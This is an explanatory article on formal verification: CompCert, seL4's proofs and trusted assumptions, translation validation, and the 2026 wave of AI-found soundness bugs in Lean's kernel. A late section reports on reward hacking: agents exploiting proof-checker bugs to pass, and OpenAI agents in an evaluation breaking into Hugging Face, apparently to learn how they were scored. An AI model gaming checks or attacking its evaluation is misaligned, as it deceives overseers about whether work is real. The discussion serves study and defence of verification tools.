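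Two other bugs made CompCert generate a PowerPC instruction containing the number −44,432, which does not fit in the instruction's 16-bit field. The proof did not rule this out because the model of the processor set no limit on the number. The assembler rejected the code, so users got an error message instead of a faulty program. Yang and colleagues also found a few crashes.

Csmith found bugs in the middle end, the passes that transform and optimise the program, of every compiler tested except CompCert. By early 2011, after about six CPU-years of testing on CompCert, its development version was the only compiler tested in which Csmith could not find any wrong-code errors.

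At the time, Csmith did not generate floating-point arithmetic, recursion, strings or dynamic memory allocation. It would also miss an error that all the compilers shared, though Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers give the same wrong answer. Csmith was designed to test the middle end, where it found large numbers of bugs in other compilers. It found none in CompCert's, which is strong evidence that the proofs made a difference.

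Regehr, one of Csmith's creators, later tested CompCert 2.0 and 2.1 on a million random programs each. By then CompCert had a pass that replaces function calls with the called function's code. Regehr left that pass unused for version 2.0 and used it heavily for version 2.1. Neither version miscompiled a program, though the first million programs exposed a bug in GCC, even with GCC's optimisations switched off. Leroy replied that Csmith had still been a great help because it had found cases the developers had forgotten, where CompCert stopped with an internal error. The correctness theorem permits such failures, so only testing would reveal them.

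### What the developers proved next

Partly in response to the Csmith reports, Leroy extended the proved part of CompCert to cover C's rules for converting between integer types, which had caused errors like the one in "bar". The developers added a proved parser in 2014 and a proved type checker in 2015. In 2016 they extended the theorem to programs compiled in separate pieces and then linked, though the linker that produces the executable remains unproved. In 2021 they moved the handling of bit fields, which pack several small values into one machine word, from an unproved step into the proved part.

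The manual now estimates that about 90% of the compiler's algorithms have proofs, including all optimisation and code generation. Elaboration, some early simplifications, assembling and linking are unproved. AbsInt's *CompCert 3.17*, the release notes for the February 2026 version, lists corrections to the elaboration of "switch" statements and to the code that evaluates constant expressions at compile time, both in the unproved front end.

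## seL4: an operating-system kernel with published proof assumptions

A compiled program usually runs on an operating system, and a fault in that system can make the program misbehave even if the program has been proved correct. The kernel is the central part of an operating system and has full control of the hardware. seL4 is a kernel with a machine-checked proof that its C code, and on some processors its machine code, matches its specification. Its developers also publish a list of what they assume without proof.

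seL4 is a microkernel, so file systems, network software and device drivers run outside it as ordinary programs. This keeps it to about 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code, while mainstream operating systems contain tens of millions. It provides little more than threads, separate regions of memory, message passing and control over processor time. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, calls it "the assembly language of OSes". It runs in military systems and in electric cars made by NIO.

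A program on seL4 can use an object, such as a page of memory, only if it holds a capability for that object. A capability is a kernel-protected token that identifies one object and specifies what its holder may do with it. Suppose a car's computer runs an entertainment program and a brake controller. If the entertainment program has no capability for the brake controller's memory, an attacker who takes over the entertainment program still cannot change that memory, provided the kernel enforces capabilities correctly.

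### From security properties to machine code

The seL4 developers describe the kernel at four levels. The abstract specification defines what each request to the kernel does. The executable design adds data structures and algorithms. Below these are the C source code and the binary. Write A, D, S and B for the sets of behaviours that the four levels allow. The refinement proofs show that

B ⊆ D ⊆ A, by way of B ⊆ S ⊆ D.

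The part from S to A is called functional correctness. It rules out any behaviour of the C code that the specification does not allow, including crashes, buffer overflows and other common programming errors.

The developers also proved that the specification enforces three security properties, and refinement carries these down to the code. Klein, Andronick and colleagues, in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, describe the whole chain. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* defines the properties:

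- Integrity: a program cannot change data without authorisation.
- Availability: a program cannot interfere with another's access to resources.
- Confidentiality: a program cannot learn information from another without authorisation.

These properties hold only if the system is set up correctly. The integrity proof does not protect the brake controller's memory if someone gives the entertainment program a capability to write to it. On some configurations, a verified start-up program reads a description of what each program may access and sets up the system to match.

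Confidentiality holds between "domains", groups of threads that take turns on the processor according to a schedule. Until recently, developers had to build one fixed schedule into the kernel, which made the confidentiality guarantee hard to use. Proofcraft (2026), a company that maintains and extends the proofs, changed this in seL4 15.0.0. A system can now load a new schedule while running, for example to give each domain longer turns during start-up, and the proofs cover the change.

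Each proof applies to one configuration, meaning a type of processor with particular build options. The table combines the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* with later news from Proofcraft. A dash means neither source reports a finished proof.

| Configuration | Functional correctness | Integrity | Confidentiality | Binary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm (Sabre Lite board) | yes | yes | yes | yes |
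| 32-bit Arm, hypervisor mode | yes | – | – | – |
| 64-bit Arm | yes | yes | since August 2026 | – |
| 64-bit RISC-V | yes | yes | yes | see below |
| 64-bit RISC-V with MCS | since June 2026 | – | – | – |
| 64-bit x86 | yes | – | – | – |

*Verified Configurations* lists no binary proof for RISC-V, although Heiser announced one in *seL4 on RISC-V Verified to Binary Code* (2021). The mixed-criticality systems (MCS) version of the kernel can strictly limit each task's processor time, so that urgent and less urgent tasks can share a processor. In March 2026, Heiser expected verification of this version to finish in 2027. Proofcraft completed the MCS functional correctness proof for RISC-V in June 2026 and is now adapting it to 64-bit Arm.

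All of these proofs are for a single processor core. Developers are working on proofs for a "multikernel", which runs a separate copy of seL4 on each core, and the seL4 Foundation's *Development Roadmap* schedules that project to finish in the third quarter of 2028. Today, the proofs do not fully cover seL4 when it runs on several cores or is built with other options.

### A proof or an assumption for every function

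People verifying thousands of lines of code could easily overlook a function. In *Which code is verified?*, a post on the seL4 forum, Anna explains how the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL prevents this.

The build system first applies the chosen options and combines the kernel's C code into one file, which leaves out code for other processors. Isabelle and the compiler both work from this file, so anyone can check whether a line of source is part of the proof's input by changing the line and seeing whether the file changes.

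The developers then list the kernel's entry points, the functions through which a program, a device or an error can enter the kernel. The main theorem covers all of them, and to prove it, the developers have to work through each function's body. If an entry point calls a function f, and f calls g, they cannot complete the proof about f without a statement of what g does. They must either prove that statement or write it down as an assumption.

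Every C function in the file has a proof, has an explicit assumption, or is never called by the running kernel. Most of the assumptions concern functions that control the hardware directly. For each processor type, two Isabelle files contain most of the assumptions, Machine_C.thy for the hardware and Init_C.thy for start-up. A reviewer can read these files without reading the proofs.

This method depends on a handwritten list of entry points. If the list is missing one, Isabelle does not require proofs for the functions that only that entry point calls. Isabelle also cannot check whether an assumption is true.

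### What the developers assume

seL4's published list has seven main assumptions. Some are about code that nobody has verified, and others are about the physical machine.

The kernel includes about 340 lines of handwritten Arm assembly, mainly for entering and leaving the kernel and for controlling hardware. A proof about C code does not cover them. If the code for leaving the kernel restored the wrong registers, one program could receive another's data even if every C function were correct. The developers check these lines by careful manual review. Other researchers have verified similar assembly code, but combining such proofs with seL4's in one framework remains difficult.

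Processors keep copies of recently used memory in a cache, and copies of recent address translations in a translation lookaside buffer, or TLB. The seL4 developers also left both out of their model of the machine. They assume that the functions that manage them are correct and have no other effect on the kernel. If the kernel takes a page away from one program and gives it to another, but a faulty function leaves the old translation in the TLB, the first program could still read the page. The developers review these functions by hand and test them heavily.

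About 1,200 lines of boot code start the kernel. The proofs begin after this code finishes and assume that it leaves the kernel in a consistent state. If the boot code set up memory wrongly, the theorems would still be true but would not apply to the running system. The developers once proved an earlier version of the boot code correct against a detailed specification, but the current proofs do not cover boot code. In the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026), Daniel Schwyn proposes moving decisions about memory and other resources into a separate program that runs before the boot code, which would make the kernel's expected starting state easier to specify.

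The fourth assumption is about virtual memory, the hardware mechanism that translates the addresses programs use into physical ones. The proofs cover how the kernel uses it to keep programs apart. But the kernel's own memory accesses also go through this translation, and the developers' model treats them as ordinary reads and writes. That is accurate only under certain conditions, such as the kernel never changing the translation of its own data. The developers listed the conditions and proved that the kernel meets them, but Isabelle does not check that the list is complete. They admit that "you have to trust us that we got all necessary conditions".

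Some devices, such as network cards, can write to memory without going through the processor. This direct memory access (DMA) bypasses the protection the kernel sets up for programs, so a faulty driver could make a network card overwrite the kernel with incoming data. The developers therefore assume that such devices are absent or behave correctly, and they tell users to verify the drivers. An IOMMU, a hardware unit that restricts which memory a device can reach, can also limit the damage, but none of the verified configurations covers its use.

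Verifying a driver adds assumptions. In an abstract from a seL4 Foundation summit, Gus O'Hanley of Galois describes verifying an existing Ethernet driver for a system that uses seL4. The proof relies on a model of the device taken from Intel's datasheet and on simplified versions of the calls to seL4. In another abstract from the same summit, Liam Murphy of UNSW Sydney warns that datasheets are often wrong or incomplete. Murphy's group instead derives its device models from the circuit descriptions of an open-source chip, which is possible only when the manufacturer publishes them.

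The developers also assume that the processor and memory work as their model describes. A cosmic ray can flip a bit in memory, and so can an attacker using Rowhammer, which reads some memory cells so often that neighbouring cells change. No proof about software can prevent these errors, so users have to choose reliable hardware, run it within its limits and protect it from tampering.

The last assumption, that the model includes every way information can leak, affects only the confidentiality proof, and the developers know it is false. Their model does not include time. If one program's activity pushes another's data out of the cache, the second program can notice that its next memory access is slower, and may be able to infer a secret from a series of such delays. The theorem still holds, but it rules out only leaks through the kernel's stored data. Researchers at UNSW Sydney are adding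 "time protection" to seL4 to close timing channels and working on proofs for it.

The kernel's bug record suggests that the list identifies the right weak points. *seL4 Proofs* reports that nobody has found a functional-correctness defect in the verified code since the developers completed that proof in 2009. Since then, they have found small defects in every class of unverified code, including the boot code, and in their assumptions about hardware and compilers. The same team wrote both kinds of code for the same kernel, so the difference is good evidence that the proofs work. The record covers only departures from the specification, so the developers also run hundreds of tests on every code change, partly to check that the specification is what they intended.

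### How the compiler left the trusted base

The original account of the proof, *seL4: Formal Verification of an Operating-System Kernel*, assumed that the compiler was correct. Sewell, Myreen and Klein removed this assumption in 2013 in *Translation Validation for a Verified OS Kernel*. They compiled seL4 with GCC and proved that this particular binary matched the C code. This is translation validation on a much larger scale than CompCert's check of register allocation, because it treats the whole compiler as untrusted.

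One of their examples is a function that averages two unsigned 32-bit numbers:

avg(i, j) = (i + j) / 2

GCC turns it into three Arm instructions: add register r1 to r0, shift r0 right by one bit, and return. The check then has three stages.

**Decompilation.** A tool in HOL4 looks up each instruction in a formal model of the Arm processor and combines the effects into one mathematical function:

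avg(r0, r1) = (r0 + r1) >> 1,

where ">> 1" shifts a number right by one bit. The tool also proves that running those exact bytes on the modelled processor leaves this value in r0 and returns to the caller. A mistake in the tool should therefore only make the proof fail.

Longer functions also keep values on the stack, a region of memory for temporary data. The C model treats local variables as separate from memory, so the tool must identify which memory accesses are to local variables. It can do this because seL4's code never takes a local variable's address.

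**Conversion to graphs.** Other tools turn both the C function and the decompiled function into graphs. Each node updates a variable, branches between two paths or calls another function. The C graph branches to a node called Err if the program would perform an operation that C forbids, such as reading from an invalid address. The existing proofs show that seL4 never performs these operations, so the check can assume the C program never reaches Err.

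**Comparison.** A program translates the two graphs into formulas and passes them to an SMT solver, which searches for values that satisfy a set of constraints. For the averaging function, the solver looks for numbers such that

i = r0, j = r1 and (i + j) / 2 ≠ (r0 + r1) >> 1.

If it establishes that there are none, the two versions agree on every input.

Loops need more work because a solver cannot follow an unlimited number of steps. If a loop runs four times and the compiler has written out its body four times, the solver first confirms that a fifth pass is impossible. For other loops, the checking program searches for a point in each version and a relation between the two versions' variables that holds whenever execution reaches those points. It then proves the relation by induction.

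Like CompCert's theorem, the check does not catch mistakes in the source. If i and j are both 4,000,000,000, their sum wraps around, and both versions of avg return 1,852,516,352.

#### Results

The binary contained 11,736 instructions. At GCC's first optimisation level, the check succeeded for 234 of 260 functions, failed for none and skipped 26: 21 functions that control hardware, 3 start-up functions with nested loops, and 2 that contain hardware operations as part of a shortcut for common requests. Decompilation took six to eight hours, and the comparison took 59 minutes. The check succeeded for most of the boot code, so the compiler had translated that code faithfully, even though nobody had proved the C version correct.

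At the second level, which seL4 normally used, the check succeeded for only 145 of 225 functions. In most of the 18 outright failures, the program could not find matching points in loops that GCC had rearranged. Using the first level instead made calls to the kernel 15–20% slower.

Sewell and colleagues found no compiler bugs, but they did find small mismatches between GCC and the C model. For example, C allows compilers to assume that a program never uses the same address for two incompatible types of data, such as whole numbers and fractions. The existing proofs had not dealt with this rule, so Sewell and colleagues added it to the conditions that seL4 has to meet. The proofs needed almost no changes.

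#### Why not CompCert?

Sewell and colleagues had tried compiling seL4 with CompCert. But CompCert's definition of C, written in Rocq, might differ from the Isabelle definition used in the seL4 proofs, especially where a kernel has to break the rules of standard C. Comparing the two would be difficult because Rocq and Isabelle use incompatible logics, and the work would have to be repeated for each program.

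Translation validation avoids this problem. The functional-correctness proof and the binary check both use the same mathematical model of seL4's C code, so it no longer matters whether that model follows the C standard. The tool that produces the model from the C text doesn't have to be trusted either. If it mistranslated a line, the model would not match the binary GCC produced, and the comparison would fail.

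#### What has to be trusted instead

The check brings several other components into the trusted base:

- **HOL4 and the Arm model.** Researchers have tested the model extensively against real processors.
- **The conversion of decompiled functions into graphs.** It is automatic, but has no proof.
- **The comparison program.** It shares some code between searching for a proof and checking it, and does not recheck every step.
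- **Two SMT solvers, Z3 and SONOLAR.** These are large programs without a small proof kernel, and seL4's own list rates them below Isabelle and HOL4.
- **Loading.** The check covers the binary file, but not the process that copies it into memory.

A follow-up paper, *Formal replay of translation validation for highly optimised c*, acknowledges that relying on the solvers "raises a question of correctness" and formalises rules for repeating the comparison inside Isabelle. In 2026, Nick Spinale of the Colias Group reported that the group had started work, funded by the seL4 Foundation, to strengthen the original tools and extend what they can handle.

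Checking GCC's output with these tools is an improvement, even though it means trusting all of them, because they can fail independently of GCC. A wrong binary would pass only if GCC made a mistake and the tools missed it, which is unlikely to happen by accident.

### The cost of the proofs, and the arrival of AI

At the time of the original proof, the kernel had 8,700 lines of C, of which the developers verified 7,500. The proof was 200,000 lines long, and the proofs have since grown to well over a million lines. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, puts the total effort at about 25 person-years, including design, programming and new tools. Heiser gives 11 person-years for the functional-correctness proof alone, excluding the reusable tools.

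Heiser adds that the effort grows with the square of the specification's size, so a kernel twice as large would take about four times as much work. Dividing a program into modules can reduce the effort, but the parts of a microkernel depend on one another too closely for this to help. This is one reason the developers keep features out of the kernel, and why some configurations have gone years without a proof.

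AI could change how much work these proofs take. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* describes a system that combines language models with Isabelle's proof tools. The models suggest proof steps, and the tools repair steps that Isabelle rejects and finish the easier goals. The system proved up to 77.6% of the theorems in a benchmark taken from seL4. But people had already decided what those theorems should state, and deciding that is a large part of the work in a new verification project.

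AI agents have produced longer proofs than seL4's. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's agents wrote more than three million lines of Lean to verify the core cryptographic protections of the messaging app Signal, down to machine instructions. Line counts in Lean and Isabelle are not directly comparable, but proofs on this scale no longer require decades of human work.

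Proofcraft's announcements of the new RISC-V and Arm proofs do not mention AI, but developers are beginning to use it for software that runs on seL4. John Hatcliff of Kansas State University describes agents that write designs, code and specifications for such systems, then test and verify the results. At set points, people review the design and confirm that the specified properties are the right ones.

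## Bugs in proof checkers and how AI finds them

The proofs about CakeML, CompCert and seL4 are only as reliable as the proof kernels that accepted them. A soundness bug may let a kernel accept a false statement, and one such bug is usually enough to prove anything. Until 2026 people found these bugs only now and then, but AI models have since made them much easier to find.

### How one false statement proves all the others

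Suppose a bug makes a checker accept 0 = 1. Let φ be any statement at all, such as "this program is correct". A short proof of φ then goes as follows:

1. 0 = 1, through the bug.
2. 0 = 1 or φ, because an "or" statement follows from either of its halves.
3. 0 ≠ 1, by ordinary arithmetic.
4. φ, because line 3 rules out the first half of line 2.

Only line 1 breaks the rules. The argument works for any φ, so anyone who has found the bug can reuse it to prove any other statement. For the same reason, people who report a soundness bug in Lean try to reduce it to a proof of False, from which Lean's rules can derive any other statement.

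An honest author would find such a bug only by chance. A program that tries millions of proofs and keeps whatever the checker accepts is more likely to find it, whether or not anyone intended it to.

### Why some kernels contain more code

The more a kernel does, the more places there are for a mistake. HOL Light's kernel needs only about 400 lines because its logic is built from very few primitives. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, contrasts such systems with Lean and Rocq, whose kernels handle recursive types directly. Rocq's kernel also handles recursive functions.

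A recursive type, which Lean and Rocq call an inductive type, is one whose members can contain other members of the same type. A list of numbers, for example, is either empty or a number followed by another list. The kernel has to reject some recursive definitions because they lead to contradictions. Suppose a user could define a type T by declaring that any proof that T is empty can be turned into a member of T, and that T has no other members. Any member of T would then contain a proof that T is empty, which is a contradiction, so T must be empty. But that argument is itself a proof that T is empty, so it can be turned into a member of T. Lean and Rocq avoid this contradiction by rejecting the definition, which they can do reliably only if the code that checks definitions is correct.

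In HOL systems, this work happens outside the kernel. A package proves that there is a smallest set satisfying the definition and uses that set to construct the new type. For a recursive function, it proves that the function exists, using the fact that each call works on something smaller than the last. Paulson, who did some of this work for Isabelle, likens it to "breaking rocks". A mistake in the package should only make a proof fail, whereas a mistake in a kernel's own code for such features could make it accept a proof of a contradiction. Paulson attributes several of Rocq's soundness bugs to how its kernel handles pattern matching in recursive functions.

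Paulson was not sure why logics like those of Lean and Rocq have such features built in, but guessed that the reason was technical. Lean might be able to derive most of its inductive types instead, since a tool described in *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) builds every kind that Lean allows from five basic ones. But the rules for computing with the new types are theorems that a proof has to cite, whereas Lean's kernel applies its built-in rules automatically.

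A small kernel does not guarantee that a proof checker is sound. Paulson acknowledges that Isabelle has had soundness bugs, and early versions of HOL had several. He still recommends HOL Light or HOL4 to anyone whose main concern is soundness.

### Bug counts before the summer of 2026

Monniaux and Boulmé counted about one critical bug a year in Rocq. Breitner, who works for Lean's developer, the Lean FRO, recalls very few such bugs in Lean over many years.

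In March 2026, Tristan Stérin used AI to search several proof checkers for soundness bugs. The search produced seven proofs of a contradiction in Rocq and some in independent checkers for Lean, but none in Lean's official kernel. If each of the seven had a separate cause, the search found as many soundness bugs in Rocq as people used to find in about seven years.

The failed search for bugs in Lean's kernel showed only that one model did not find any with the time and help it had. Within five months, people using AI had found several.

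### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually leads to 1 if you repeatedly halve even numbers and triple odd numbers and add 1. Extensive testing has found no exception, but language models had recently found counterexamples to other conjectures, so a disproof was conceivable.

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar, one of the researchers behind the verified prover Candle, published a disproof made with AI assistance. The disproof contained none of the placeholders that Lean users put in for missing proofs. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did nanoda, an independent checker that Chris Bailey wrote in another language, Rust.

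The disproof relied on a bug unrelated to the Collatz conjecture. According to De Moura's *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026), the kernel mishandled nested inductive types, which refer to themselves through another type, such as a tree whose branches are a list of smaller trees. The kernel converts such a type into a simpler form before checking it, but the conversion sometimes dropped part of the definition, so that part was never checked. De Moura calls this an implementation bug, not a flaw in Lean's theory.

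Nanoda did check the part that Lean's kernel missed, but it had an unrelated bug, a missing check in its code for reading one field of a structured value. Jeremy Chen had already reported that bug, and nanoda's current version no longer had it, but the disproof passed a version about a week old that still did. The disproof used both bugs by putting an expression that the old nanoda wrongly accepted in the place that Lean's kernel never checked.

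On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a small proof of False and reported the bug. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour later and released it the same day. The release notes, *Lean 4.32.2* (Lean Language Reference, 2026), warn that someone could again combine a bug in the kernel with an unrelated bug in another checker.

It is still unclear why the two bugs surfaced in the same month. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. Breitner suggested that models strong enough to find the bugs had just become available. A third checker, lean4lean, had a different author, but its code for inductive types was a port of the official kernel's, so that part was not independent and had the same bug.

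#### Why ordinary users did not meet the bug

When someone types a definition into Lean, a component called the elaborator translates it into the form that the kernel checks. The elaborator would have caught the faulty definition in the disproof, so only a metaprogram could reach the bug. Metaprograms are programs that users write to run while Lean processes a file, and they can pass definitions straight to the kernel.

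Some people therefore proposed restricting metaprograms. De Moura rejects the idea because the elaborator is not part of the trusted base, so the kernel should not need it to filter its input. An attacker could also bypass the elaborator by tampering with Lean's compiled files or its memory.

### The summer bug hunt

Kumar's bug was the second soundness bug that Lean's developers had patched within a week. On 22 July they had fixed one that Patrick Hulin found with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Exploiting that bug required running a metaprogram in the same process as the kernel. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) points out that such a program already has more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted.

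Lean's developers recommend a tool called comparator for checking proofs whose author may be dishonest. Comparator runs the submitted code in a sandbox, exports the finished proof as plain data, and checks the data without running any of the author's code. This blocks proofs that exploit Hulin's bug, but not those that exploit Kumar's.

After the Collatz case, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI helped the Lean FRO search the kernel with an AI model specialised in cybersecurity. De Moura lists six repairs that resulted. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), the notes for the release of 10 August, classifies each of them:

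| Part of Lean at fault | Found by | Soundness bug? | Could it get past comparator? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitions with hidden contents | Hulin, with GPT-5.6 Sol | yes | no |
| Nested inductive types, missing check | Kumar, with AI assistance | yes | yes |
| Nested inductive types, clashing names | Selsam, with OpenAI's model | yes | no |
| Distinguishing propositions from other types | Selsam, with OpenAI's model | yes | yes |
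| Module system | Selsam, with OpenAI's model | yes | no |
| Variables left without a meaning | Selsam, with OpenAI's model | possibly | no |
| Certain recursive definitions | Selsam, with OpenAI's model | none known | – |
| Other code for inductive types | Selsam, with OpenAI's model | no | – |

Three of the model's six findings were definite soundness bugs, and only one of those put existing comparator users at risk. The same release includes four other changes that make the kernel stricter but don't fix a known bug.

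According to de Moura, nanoda caught all the mistakes that Selsam found. Two days before de Moura's post, Paulson had objected that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had detected a soundness error that a kernel had let through, and both kinds of program had just wrongly accepted the Collatz disproof. Selsam's results are nearly a counterexample, but Selsam was looking for bugs, and nobody had yet believed a false proof that nanoda then exposed.

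On 24 August, de Moura published a second postmortem, covering the whole bug hunt. By October, he considered AI agents "very effective" at finding vulnerabilities in software, including Lean's kernel (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). Trail of Bits was trying out GPT-5.6 for code review when it came across a bug outside the kernel, in Lean's string-handling code, that made its false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem possible.

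Breitner describes the rise in bug reports, which other proof assistants also saw, as a short spike. It may have been short because AI cleared a backlog of old mistakes in code that changes slowly. That would be good news for users, though a stronger model may find mistakes that this year's models missed.

### Do AI agents exploit checkers without being asked?

Hulin, Selsam and Trail of Bits were all examining Lean's code or looking for faults in it. An AI agent asked for a proof might instead find a bug and use it without telling anyone, which would be more worrying. This matters to AI companies because they can train models by rewarding them for every proof that Lean accepts, and a proof that exploits a bug earns the same reward as a real one. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model learns to score well in ways its developers did not intend.

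Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about doing mathematics in Lean, treats two opposite views as too simple. One is that anything Lean accepts is definitely correct. The other, which some people already hold, is that Lean's approval means little because Lean has had one soundness bug, probably has more, and will be checking the output of models that hack their rewards.

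So far there is little evidence of agents doing this. In December 2025, Rute (2025) wrote on Lean's discussion forum that it had been "rare so far" for AI systems to exploit quirks of Lean to make a proof look believable. Rute's remark covered much more than kernel bugs, including tricks as simple as placing contradictory assumptions before a theorem. A year later, after the bug hunt, Breitner had still not seen an agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless explicitly asked to. Breitner called the apparent exceptions "publicity stunts" in which people made an agent look sneaky.

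The Collatz disproof is not an exception either, if *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* is right about its origin. In this September 2026 post, formal-methods specialists Max and Thomas bet on whether a false AI-generated proof will fool experts. Max says Kumar knew about the bug and used it "cheekily" to help launch a company that uses Candle.

Max also writes that it is unclear whether OpenAI found all the soundness bugs it reported by looking for them, or whether some turned up because a model was reward hacking. De Moura's account of Selsam's work describes a deliberate search, which makes reward hacking a less likely explanation for those six mistakes. Nobody has published evidence that settles the question for every report.

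Agents have attacked other parts of their tests. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluator METR concluded in August that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation scored them. Max therefore thinks it is unreasonable to assume that agents under similar pressure won't attack a proof checker. Breitner's observation does not rule out such attacks, because much of the relevant training happens inside companies, and a successful exploit would look like any other accepted proof until someone examined it.

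#### A bet on whether experts would notice

Max and Thomas made a $256 bet. Max wins if, within a year, someone publishes a flawed AI-generated Lean proof that passes comparator, at least two experienced Lean programmers discuss it, and the flaw takes at least 48 hours to find. The flaw may be a bug in Lean or a subtly wrong theorem statement.

Both bettors expect people to find more soundness bugs and some models to cheat. Thomas, who writes and reviews metaprograms for Lean's mathematical library, is betting that the cheating will be easy to spot. An exploit tends to work only when Lean processes the code in the particular way the exploit was built for. If someone writes out the faulty definition from the Collatz disproof as ordinary source code and feeds it back into Lean, the elaborator reports an error. Trying to inspect the definition in Lean's editor also produces an error. The code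 needed to interfere with Lean's normal processing is distinctive too, and sometimes a text search is enough to find it.

Max points to computer security, where attackers have often found routes that defenders had not imagined, and to how quickly models are improving. According to Max, everyone who reviewed Kumar's disproof, including the AI model Claude, could tell that it cheated. But Kumar was not trying to hide a bug from experts for long, whereas a model under pressure to pass both the kernel and a review might try to.

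Thomas concedes that the case for the defence is weaker when proofs are long. A small exploit is easy to find in a short proof, but AI can hide one in a hundred million lines. Proofs are already approaching that length. De Moura mentions a Lean project on the general Courtade–Kumar theorem that has more than 50 million lines.

Both also worry about how such training would affect the model. A model that learned to defeat Lean's kernel and a company's monitoring could probably fool many people too. They want AI companies to keep training models to write proofs, but to consider first what else a model might learn from a checker it can cheat.

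## Using several proof checkers, and proving a checker correct

The bug hunt in the summer of 2026 led to repairs in Lean's kernel, but it did not guarantee that no mistakes remained. By the end of the year, Lean's developers were working on three ways to reduce the risk: having other programs recheck each proof, simplifying the logic so that a kernel has less to do, and proving a checker correct.

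### How much a second checker adds

If two checkers each have probability p of accepting a given false proof, and they fail independently, both accept it with probability p². For p = 0.001, that is one in a million.

In practice, some failures have a common cause. Let b be the share of each checker's failures that the other checker has too. The probability that both accept the false proof is then about

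bp + ((1 − b)p)².

The first term covers the common failures, and the second covers separate failures that happen to coincide. With p = 0.001 and b = 0.1, this gives

0.0001 + 0.0009² ≈ 0.0001,

or one in 10,000, which is about a hundred times the risk that independence would predict. These numbers are only illustrative, because nobody has good estimates of p or b for proof checkers. But they show where the risk lies. A third checker with the same common failures would shrink only the second term, which is already tiny, while halving b would roughly halve the total.

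Several kinds of mistake could affect more than one of Lean's checkers. In the Collatz case, lean4lean had the same bug as the official kernel because its author had ported that part of the kernel's code. A mistake in the export program would affect every checker that reads the exported file. A contradiction in Lean's logic would affect all the checkers, because they all implement it.

The formula also assumes that nobody designs the proof to fool both checkers. The two bugs behind the Collatz disproof were unrelated, so they would not have counted towards b, yet a single proof exploited both. A second checker makes it harder for an author to find such a combination, but multiplying probabilities is a poor way to estimate how much harder.

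### An experiment with 27 programs

Engineers have long used the same idea for ordinary software. In N-version programming, several teams each write a program from the same specification, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority's answer. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such versions fail independently.

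Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million test cases. The programs were individually very reliable, and six never failed. But at least two versions failed on 1,255 of the tests, far more than if the failures had been independent. On two tests, eight versions failed. The students had worked separately, but different people made mistakes on the same inputs because some inputs were hard to handle correctly.

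Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused these critics of misdescribing their work and pointed out that they had examined only one hypothesis, that versions fail independently. They had not shown that extra versions are useless. Extra versions can still reduce failures considerably, but by much less than multiplying their failure probabilities would suggest.

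Testing cannot easily show how much a second checker reduces the risk of accepting a false proof. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that at the very low failure rates life-critical systems require, no experiment can justify assuming that programs fail independently, and that informal arguments are too weak to replace one. If two programs should fail together only once in a billion runs, a tester would need billions of runs to notice that they fail together more often. Proof checkers are also hard to test because there is no typical stream of false proofs to test them on.

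Cost used to limit N-version programming, because N versions cost about N times as much as one. According to the blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), language models have made programs so much cheaper to write that people are again experimenting with many implementations of the same specification. Projects can therefore afford more checkers, but b may also rise, because a model that writes ten checkers may misread the same rule in all of them.

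### Lean's collection of checkers

Lean's developers responded to the bugs partly by encouraging people to write more checkers. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public collection that tests these checkers, had 36 of them by December 2026, according to Breitner. Its tests include the exploit from the Collatz case and a related one, so someone writing a new checker can find out whether it makes the same mistake. Shared tests are a good way to remove known bugs from every checker, but they don't cover difficult cases that nobody has thought of.

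Rechecking has also become easier. Since version 4.35.0, Lean has had a "lake check" command that exports a project's proofs and rechecks them in a sandbox with a stripped-down program built around the official kernel. De Moura explains that the "paranoid" option adds four other checkers: nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron. It also runs a version of the official kernel that stops if it detects corrupted memory, where the ordinary version might give a wrong answer without warning.

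The best evidence of how much these checkers differ in practice is de Moura's report that nanoda caught all six mistakes that Selsam's AI-assisted search found in the official kernel. This is encouraging, but six is a small sample. Even if one in ten of the official kernel's bugs were also in nanoda, the chance of finding no shared bug among six would be 0.9⁶, or about 53%. Bringing that chance below 5% would take 29 bugs in a row with none shared.

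### Should the kernel do less?

Paulson thinks that rechecking stored proofs addresses the wrong problem. In the July 2026 post contrasting HOL's small kernels with those of Lean and Rocq, Paulson argued that a proof assistant should assume very little and derive the rest. Set theory needs only a few principles for forming sets, and simple type theory, the basis of HOL, needs only a little logic and a theory of functions. Everything else, even binary arithmetic, can be built from these outside the kernel.

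Paulson's second complaint is that stored proofs take up a great deal of memory without bringing enough benefit to justify it. He compares them to "driving everywhere pulling a spare car on a trailer". In the Collatz case, both the original checker and the backup failed. He adds that storing proofs caused the failure, because only the logics that store them seem to need so much in the kernel.

The complaint about size is fair. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) lists an exported proof that is more than 61 GB unpacked. De Moura accepts that the current method will not work for the libraries of a billion lines or more that some Lean users now propose. Lean's developers are working on a more compact file format and on ways to recheck only what has changed.

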